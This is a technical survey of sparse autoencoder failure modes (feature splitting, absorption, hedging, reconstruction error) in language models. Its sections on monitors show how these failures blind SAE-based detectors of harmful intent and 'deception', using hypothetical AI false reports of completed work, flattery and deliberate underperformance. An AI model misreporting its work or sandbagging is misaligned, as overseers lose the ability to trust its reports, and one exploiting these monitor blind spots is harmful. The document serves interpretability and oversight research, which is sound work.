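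Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a rule for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. In an optimal dictionary, if one latent fires only when another is active, the two must point in the same direction. A "labrador" latent therefore can't coexist with a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. Separate latents for each breed can be stable, because no two of them fire together. Punctuation could split in the same way into commas, full stops and question marks. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this example to point out that the missing general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour.

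Widening the dictionary further doesn't end the splitting. Whenever an activation uses two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing at that activation could reproduce it with a smaller L1 penalty. In the limit, the best dictionary has one latent for each direction from the decoder bias to a data point, except for points so close to the bias that encoding them isn't worth the penalty. This is nearly the lookup table that Karvonen and colleagues warned about.

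Evidence for this theory from trained SAEs is mixed. Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 SAE and found none that broke the rule on text like the training data. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, mostly because one latent fired only when another did. Latents that divide a concept neatly on text like the training data may therefore overlap on other text.

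*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 known concepts. Splitting appeared in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents. The merging that theory predicted never appeared, even when every concept belonged to a parent-child pair. But these results hardly test the theory, because the SAEs were far from the sparse solutions it describes. They recovered only 0.42% of the concepts, and their codes were about ten times denser than the true ones.

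### Splitting and composition

Splitting spreads one concept over several latents, whereas *composition* merges several concepts into one latent. The "uppercase L" latent is an example of both, because it covers only part of "starts with L" and merges that concept with "uppercase". A dictionary needs 28 latents to represent the 26 letters and two cases separately, and 52 to represent every combination. A small dictionary may not have room for the combinations, but a large one can use them to make its codes sparser.

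To look for composition in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are another SAE's dictionary directions. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called "meta-latents", and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from four of them on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

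These decompositions were often meaningful. When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be missing. Shi and colleagues also note that the method examines only the dictionary's weights. It doesn't test whether the language model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE is trained for sparsity too, so its own units could be merged or split.

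### Whether any dictionary size gives the right units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might reveal a model's "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique (it has no alternative version), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features can be divided). They argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set at any size.

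Leask and colleagues test completeness with *SAE stitching*, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent usually duplicates something already there and has to replace the old latents rather than join them. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by cosine similarity to their closest match in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they treat a latent as new if this similarity is below 0.7.

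By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher where this latent fired than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. But some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Larger SAEs thus capture more information but also have more latents that merge concepts.

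The evidence comes from two small language models and doesn't include the largest SAEs. As Shi and colleagues point out, the 0.7 threshold also imposes a sharp boundary on similarities that vary continuously. The results are good evidence against assuming that a bigger dictionary is closer to the truth, but they can't rule out that some other method might find canonical units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

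Better training might not help either. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, shows that the objective favors merging and splitting even with unlimited data. It also distinguishes finding a concept's direction from finding the inputs on which the concept is present. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, the two L latents could together fire on exactly the right tokens even though neither points along $w_L$.

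If the training objective causes feature splitting, one remedy is to change it. Jin and colleagues added a consistency penalty and report less splitting with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

### What a split costs a monitor

In a hypothetical example, a monitor scans text in which harmful intent is present on 1,000 tokens. The SAE has divided the concept evenly among eight latents, so each fires on a different 125 of those tokens. Reviewers have found and labelled two of the latents, and the monitor uses only these. It detects 250 tokens, so its recall is 25%.

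Monitoring all eight latents raises recall to 100%, but it also adds their false alarms together. Suppose each latent fires on 100 harmless tokens, with no overlap between latents. The table compares this case with one where the six unlabelled latents fire on 400 harmless tokens each, and with an SAE that represents the whole concept with a single latent that fires on 100.

| Latents watched | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
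|---|---|---|---|
| Two of eight | 25% | 200 | 56% |
| All eight, equally precise | 100% | 800 | 56% |
| All eight, six less precise | 100% | 2,600 | 28% |
| One undivided latent | 100% | 100 | 91% |

If the eight latents are equally precise, combining them quadruples both correct and false alarms, so precision stays the same. Reviewers would still have eight times as many false alarms to check as with an undivided latent. Raising the thresholds would reduce that number but lower recall again.

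An incomplete monitor can also perform much worse when the latents divide the concept into meaningful pieces like topics than when they divide it at random. Suppose the 1,000 tokens come from 100 harmful requests with ten tokens each, and the monitor flags a request if a watched latent fires on any of its tokens. If the eight latents divide the tokens at random, a monitor that watches two of them flags about 94% of the requests. If each latent covers one topic, such as fraud or weapons, the same monitor flags only 25% and misses six topics completely.

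### When the pieces can be put back together

Chanin and colleagues regard splitting as "not necessarily problematic", because people can still recognise the pieces, and two latents for L may be more useful than one. Separate latents make it easier, for example, for a company that might want to block requests about weapons but send suspected fraud to a human reviewer. When the company needs the general concept, it can combine the latents using a k-sparse probe or group latents with similar directions. In the example with perpendicular concepts, the two L latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, far more than unrelated directions would normally have in a large model.

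Latents for the same concept can't always be grouped by how similar their directions are. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, in which statistics on which latents fire together separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but cosine similarity did not. Nobody has yet compared these grouping methods on data where the correct groups are known.

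Grouping by label works only if the latents have recognisable meanings. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found a case where they didn't. They trained SAEs on GPT-2's activations from sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. The order of the two names is a simple yes-or-no property, yet the SAEs divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of examples with no clear meaning in common. Makelov and colleagues could edit the property by replacing a single direction computed from labelled examples, so the model did represent it in a simple form.

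Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and training sets, so chance alone didn't explain the split. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than an ideal dictionary with one latent per cluster, because the extra latents could also fit the scatter within each cluster. A split can therefore lower the loss without matching any subdivision a person would recognise.

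Readable labels can also make a concept look more neatly divided among latents than it is. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes five coffee latents in a single SAE. The researchers chose ten words to match each latent's description, but the latents responded to coffee-related words in general.

Latents are harder to group when a concept is split into many of them, even if each one is clear, because researchers need examples of every part of the concept to find them all. If eight latents each cover one of eight equally common kinds of harm, but the labelled examples include only six kinds, a probe trained on those examples would not learn to use the other two latents, and its recall would be at most 75%. The test set would also lack those two kinds, so the measured recall could still be 100%.

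Splitting can also leave each latent's value too small to notice. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that a larger dictionary can rebuild one vector from several latents that fire together, so each gets only a fraction of the value a single latent would have had. If eight latents with nearly the same direction equally share a concept of strength 1, each has a value of about 0.125. An alarm set at 0.5 on each latent would miss the concept. Adding the values before applying the threshold solves this if we know which latents belong together. But a JumpReLU SAE could set values this small to zero, leaving nothing to add.

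## Feature absorption: a general latent that fails to fire

Feature absorption is harder to notice than a concept's split into uppercase and lowercase latents, which is visible in the labels. With absorption, the general concept still has a latent that fires on most of the right tokens. That latent's label looks correct because people usually label a latent from texts where it fires, so they miss the texts where it should fire but doesn't.

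### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the "starts with S" latent, which does not fire on "short", in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The latent has an F1 of 0.81. The model can spell "short", and a linear probe on the activation detects its first letter, but a latent for "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word fires in place of the "starts with S" latent.

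The direction of this "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S. That is about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's similarity, though well above the 0.02 typical of unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

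Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They gave it examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for "short". They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the model was getting the first letter from the S component of that latent and not from something else about the word.

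### Why sparsity rewards the gap

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in their toy model with four perpendicular concepts. The parent concept is present on 25% of inputs, and the child is present on 5%, always with the parent. Each has strength 1 and a direction of length 1, written $w_p$ for the parent and $w_c$ for the child. The table compares the codes from two dictionaries. One has separate directions for the parent and child. In the other, the child latent has absorbed the parent, so its direction is $(w_p + w_c)/\sqrt2$.

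| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Separate (parent, child) | Absorbed (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Parent and child | 5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | 75% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbed one is sparser. The pair's expected L0 falls from $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ to $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$, and its expected L1 falls from 0.30 to $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt2 \approx 0.271$. The parent latent now fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall is 80%, while its precision is still 100%.

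Weak parent concepts have the most to lose. If the parent is present in amount $a$ and the child in amount $b$, always in the same ratio, absorption lowers the L1 penalty on that input by

$$a + b - \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59, or 59% of what the parent latent would have added. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the reduction is about 95% of the parent's contribution. A faint general concept can therefore add almost nothing to the penalty if a strong specific latent carries it.

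Training can also move towards absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). They set the weights as follows:

| Latent | Encoder row | Dictionary direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $w_p - \delta w_c$ | $w_p$ |
| Child | $w_c$ | $w_c + \delta w_p$ |

If only the parent is present, the code is $(1, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $w_p$. If both are present, the code is $(1-\delta, 1)$, and the reconstruction is

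$$(1-\delta)\,w_p + (w_c + \delta w_p) = w_p + w_c.$$

Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, the expected L1 penalty is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

Each increase in $\delta$ lowers the penalty, at a rate of $p_{11}$, so any child that ever occurs creates pressure towards absorption.

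The child's direction in this proof has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but SAE designers normally fix it at 1. Doing so raises the toy's L1 penalty at $\delta = 1$ from 0.25 to 0.271 and changes the factor $2 - \delta$ to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. The new factor also keeps decreasing as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion still holds. The proof covers only this family of weights and doesn't show that training must stay within it, but the SAE in the toy experiment did learn the absorbed solution.

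Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch so that an average of $k$ latents fire per input. They used 12 concepts and $k = 2$. Ten of the concepts were each present in 15% of inputs, the parent in 40%, and the child in 60% of the inputs containing the parent. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 concepts on average, slightly too many for each to have its own latent firing. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, below the limit of 2.

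### When the general latent fires weakly

In the toy, the parent's strength never changes, so the child latent can carry exactly the right amount of it. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the SAE learned a compromise that they call *partial absorption*:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
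| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values match the formula with $\delta \approx 0.78$. The child latent adds a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. When the parent's strength falls below 0.78, nothing is missing, so the parent latent turns off. The child latent then adds slightly too much of the parent's direction.

Absorption can also occur when the child doesn't always imply the parent. In another test, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent latent was 0.67 when both were present and 1.00 when the parent was alone, so $\delta \approx 0.33$. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would still detect the parent at full strength. But if the parent had a strength of 0.3 and the child a strength of 1, the parent latent would be zero.

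### Measuring absorption

First letters make a convenient test because everyone knows the right answer for every word. To calculate an *absorption rate*, Chanin and colleagues train a linear probe for each letter and use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents, including any that have split. They then collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. For each of these tokens, they estimate how much every latent affects the model's spelling. They count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

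- its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent

The rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, the estimate uses a random sample of 200.

Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. The cosine threshold is loose, since about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass it. The second threshold is much stricter, and they report that any value between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well.

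The rate is probably an underestimate, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, because none of them has a dominant effect. It also excludes every token on which a main latent fires at all. In the partial absorption example, a parent latent at 0.22 would count as working, even though a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

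The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer. After that, changing a latent at the word's position hardly affects the answer, so the test would find no absorption even if the SAE had a lot of it.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced this causal test with one that works at every layer. They measure how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. If the main latents supply less of it than the activation contains, the token's score is

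$$\frac{\text{amount from other latents}}{\text{amount from other latents} + \text{amount from main latents}},$$

counting only latents that add a positive amount. Tokens where the main latents supply enough score zero. The final score is the average over all the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. This includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents, both of which Karvonen and colleagues found to be common in some SAEs.

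The revised score may be too high, however, because it sets no minimum for another latent's contribution. Suppose the main latent has a strength of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the probe, while 60 unrelated latents also have a strength of 1. About half of these overlap positively with the probe by chance, and together they add about 0.5. The token could then score $0.5/(0.5+0.6) \approx 0.45$ without any absorption. Unlike the original test, the revised score also doesn't show whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

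*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar average and a stricter measure called *full absorption*, which requires the main latents to be at zero and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the probe's direction. An unrelated latent would typically supply only a few per cent, so chance overlap is much less of a problem. The paper compares ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 with a method that uses subspaces instead of single directions, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

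### Wider and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. The rate showed no clear pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and in both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, so absorption isn't specific to Gemma or to one way of enforcing sparsity.

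Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends with their revised score, on SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and on Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million. The toy model predicts these trends because a wider dictionary has room for more latents that represent specific concepts, each of which can absorb a general concept, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of turning off a latent.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but also makes latents less precise. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 had latents with high precision and low recall, while a high L0 reversed this. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, and the latents never matched the linear probe.

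### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy changes the training loss so that it rises when a general latent fails to fire where it should. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains several nested dictionaries at once. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss sums the errors at every level.

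In the toy model, suppose the smallest level contains only the parent latent. When both concepts are present and the parent latent fires, this level leaves out $w_c$, with a squared error of 1. If the parent latent doesn't fire, the level leaves out both concepts and the error is 2. The parent latent's failure to fire adds an average of 0.05 to the loss, while absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.029 times the L1 weight $\lambda$. Absorption would lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above 1.7, and Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003 in their toy model.

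Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data, where the parent latents kept firing alongside their child latents. They then tested them on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent still fired on both.

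On Gemma 2 2B, they compared SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training with the five nested levels took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues later confirmed the advantage on absorption and found that it grew with dictionary size, because absorption increased only slightly in wider Matryoshka SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, though, Matryoshka SAEs often did no better than others on the benchmark overall.

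### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption leads to a different problem. When an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of one into the latent for the other. This mixing, called *feature hedging*, comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty that causes absorption.

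They trained an SAE with only one latent on a parent and child with the same frequencies as in the absorption toy. Ideally, the latent would represent the parent and ignore the child. Instead, its direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. We can derive this by finding the direction $\cos\theta\,w_p + \sin\theta\,w_c$ that leaves the least squared error when the encoder uses the same direction. The minimum occurs where

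$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.25 - 0.05} = 0.5,$$

so $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. The mixed direction reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent and mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a *negative* component of the other, which has no latent of its own. If they tend to occur together, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing. When the SAE had a latent for each concept, it learned both correctly if they were only correlated, but a strict hierarchy led to absorption.

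Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had been hedging, some of its direction should move to the new ones. In one SAE, a new latent for CSS stylesheet links took over part of an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute those links use. Hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still occurred with 65,536.

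Matryoshka SAEs reintroduce hedging because their inner levels are narrow dictionaries. In the toy model, the inner level that keeps the parent latent firing also causes it to include some of the child. Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder row, while hedging adds a positive one, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso reduced the weight of the inner levels until the effects roughly cancelled. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

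On Gemma 2 2B, each level's weight was 0.75 times that of the next level out, so the innermost of five levels had a weight of about 0.32. This SAE did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, sparse probing and one test of how well latents separate concepts, and still scored well on absorption. However, one set of weights can't balance every parent-child pair, because the right balance depends on how often the two occur together.

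### When L0 is set too low

Hedging can also occur in a dictionary with enough latents if too few of them may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five artificial concepts, with an average of two present at a time. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five. When they set L0 to 1.8, training mixed correlated concepts together, even though it started from the correct dictionary.

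A larger test had 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average. At an L0 of 5, the squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the true dictionary. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true number, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will leave it. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when they lowered it to the right value, while one that started too low never fully recovered.

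Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between dictionary directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this standard. The estimate is rough because in some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0. The right L0 may also differ between latents, so one setting could be too high for some and too low for others.

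Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests, and single latents for first letters worked best at 25 to 100. The results may disagree partly because the tests use different numbers of latents. Some of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes combined 16 latents, which can compensate for the lower precision of each one. A monitor that relies on a single latent may need a different L0 from one that combines several.

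### Other remedies and a different meaning of absorption

Penalising overlap between latents sounds like a direct cure, but it depends on which vectors the penalty compares. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) arranges latents in two levels and penalises overlap between one top-level latent's encoder row and another's dictionary direction. In the absorption proof, these vectors are already perpendicular:

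$$\langle w_p - \delta w_c,\; w_c + \delta w_p \rangle = \delta - \delta = 0.$$

The child's encoder row is also perpendicular to the parent's dictionary direction, so the penalty is zero however much absorption occurs. The architecture also penalises the error when the top level reconstructs the activation alone. This term could help, and it works like the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE. A penalty on overlap between dictionary directions would discourage absorption, but it would also push apart concepts whose true directions are similar.

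*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using matching pursuit to choose latents one at a time. If the parent and child had separate directions, this would select both. But if the child's direction has already absorbed the parent's, the first step selects it and leaves nothing for the parent latent to reconstruct. The method can't repair an absorbed dictionary, so it has to prevent absorption during training.

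A more recent theory uses the word "absorption" for almost the reverse process. In work by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, a shared parent direction replaces the latents for its children. Suppose $k$ children are present at once, such as several kinds of fruit, and each consists of the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. Encoding the children separately costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty per active latent. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

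$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten. With one child, the threshold is infinite, so this kind of absorption can't explain the "short" example, where only one specific word is present.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the threshold on artificial data and found patterns consistent with it in SAEs on Pythia-160M, using held-out families of nouns. They measured how strongly the dictionary represented a family's shared direction compared with its members. The results are evidence that hierarchy shapes SAE dictionaries, but they don't show how often a general latent fails to fire.

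### A "deception" latent with exceptions

Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "deception" and a more specific one for false reports of completed work, such as a model claiming to have run tests it never ran. Deception is present on 1,000 tokens, 200 of them in false reports. If the specific latent absorbs the general direction, the "deception" latent fires on the other 800 tokens, for a recall of 80%, but on none of the 200 in false reports. Lowering the threshold for flagging deception wouldn't help, because the latent's value on those 200 tokens is exactly zero.

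A wider dictionary could make this worse. Researchers might want separate latents for false reports, flattery and deliberately poor performance on tests, but each one could create another case in which the general latent fails to fire. They could add the specific latents to the monitor, but they would have to recognise them all, which would be harder if an absorbing latent seemed to be about something harmless. For example, a latent for "task finished" could absorb some of the deception direction if most claims of finishing a task in the training data were false. A monitor that included this latent would also flag honest reports.

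This example extrapolates from results on other concepts. The absorption rates reported by Chanin, Karvonen, Bussmann and their colleagues all come from first letters, and the children's-story example concerns female words. The two 2026 papers go beyond spelling to families of concepts and of nouns. None of these results measures absorption for deception, harmful intent or refusal, so the rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK is weak evidence of how often a "deception" latent would fail to fire.

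Absorption could be less common for deception than for spelling. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and a language model's vocabulary contains thousands of words that can each have their own latent. Specific kinds of deception are rarer in training text, so the SAE may lack the specific latents that absorption requires. The model might also lack a single direction shared by all kinds of deception. But if it has one, and the SAE has learned latents for particular kinds, the same sparsity pressure applies. This pressure could be strong when the general direction is faint and the specific concept is prominent, because absorption then avoids nearly all of the penalty that the general latent would add.

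## What reconstruction error contains and what the score hides

Absorption moves a concept to the wrong latent without harming the reconstruction. Concepts can also drop out of the reconstruction, and variance explained is a poor indicator of which ones are missing.

Variance explained is a weighted average over directions. Take any set of perpendicular directions that spans the activation space. Let $w_i$ be the share of the total variance along direction $i$, and $\text{FVU}_i$ the fraction of that variance that the SAE fails to reproduce. Squared lengths along perpendicular directions add up, so

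$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{FVU}_i .$$

A direction with little variance hardly affects the total reconstruction error. Suppose centred activations have an average squared length of 1, and a concept has strength 0.3 wherever it is present. If it is present on half of all tokens, it contributes $0.3^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 2.25% of the variance. If it is present on one token in 10,000, it contributes 0.0009%. Losing the rarer concept completely would lower an SAE's score from 80% to 79.9991%.

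### The predictable part of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error term itself. They collected about 247,000 activations per layer from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, for which public SAEs exist, and looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation. This splits the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

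When an SAE has no latent for a concept, the resulting error tends to be a linear function of the input $x$. For example, if the SAE reconstructs everything except the concepts in one subspace, and that subspace is perpendicular to the rest, the error is the projection of $x$ onto it. When a concept has a latent but the SAE reconstructs the wrong amount of it, the error is harder to predict linearly from $x$, because it depends on which latents crossed their thresholds.

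Shrinkage would also produce linear error, since an SAE that reconstructed every activation $x$ as $0.9x$ would leave an error of $0.1x$. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

The linear part often made up about half of the error's variance, but ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Its share fell as dictionaries grew wider and L0 rose. In the middle layers, where the most SAEs were available, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced only the linear part, while nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the activations' variance. The fitted curves suggest that some linear error would remain even at very large widths. Raising L0 reduced both parts. Large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

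Engels and colleagues suggest that linear error consists mostly of concepts the SAE hasn't learned, plus dense structure that no sparse code can capture, and that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents were about five percentage points easier to explain. These differences fit the hypothesis but are small.

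They also tested the split on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, where they controlled the amount of each kind of error. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the activations from random directions, the method gave misleading results even without any noise. The estimate of the linear part's size is therefore reliable, but it is still uncertain what that part contains.

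Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy method related to orthogonal matching pursuit. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error barely changed. If the SAE does introduce this error, the dictionary probably contributes more to it than the encoder does, although a greedy method doesn't always find the best code.

Results from SAEs trained on narrower data support the idea that much of the linear part of the error consists of missing concepts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size and left less linear error. A dictionary that doesn't have to cover unrelated subjects has more room for medical concepts. Some of the gain may come from the training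 examples all having the same format, since repetitive text is easier to reconstruct.

### Whether the model uses what the SAE leaves out

Reconstruction error matters less if it has little effect on the model's output. But in 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 seemed unusually harmful for their size. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

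The comparison was unfair because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random noise was spread evenly over all directions, including many to which the model is less sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap and tried more realistic noise, moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two other activations. This changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match was closer in some layers than in others.

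If activations are sums of concept directions, the difference between two activations is a mixture of concepts. On that assumption, SAE errors are about as damaging as a random mixture of the model's own concepts, which makes them harmful but not peculiar. Engels and colleagues likewise found that both parts of the error contribute to the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report by Tim Hua and other participants in AI Safety Camp, describes a test in which Gemma 2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The full model's performance was set to 1, and its performance with every component held at its average was set to 0. Replacing the error terms at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents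 in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85.

The later latents therefore depended on information that SAEs in earlier layers had left in the error term. This information may have been the subject's number or an intermediate step in computing it. The result comes from one grammatical task, and the intervention changed many layers at once, but it shows that behaviour can depend on the error term even for a concept as common as a plural subject.

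### One direction with most of the variance

In some models, one direction has so much variance that the usual score mostly measures how well that direction is reconstructed. The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early MLP layers produce these values, which help create *attention sinks*, tokens that attract much of the model's attention whatever the text is about.

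A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose 2% of tokens have a component of length 50 along one direction, and everything else in the activations has a total variance of 1. The large component has a variance of $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 50^2 = 49$, or 98% of the total.

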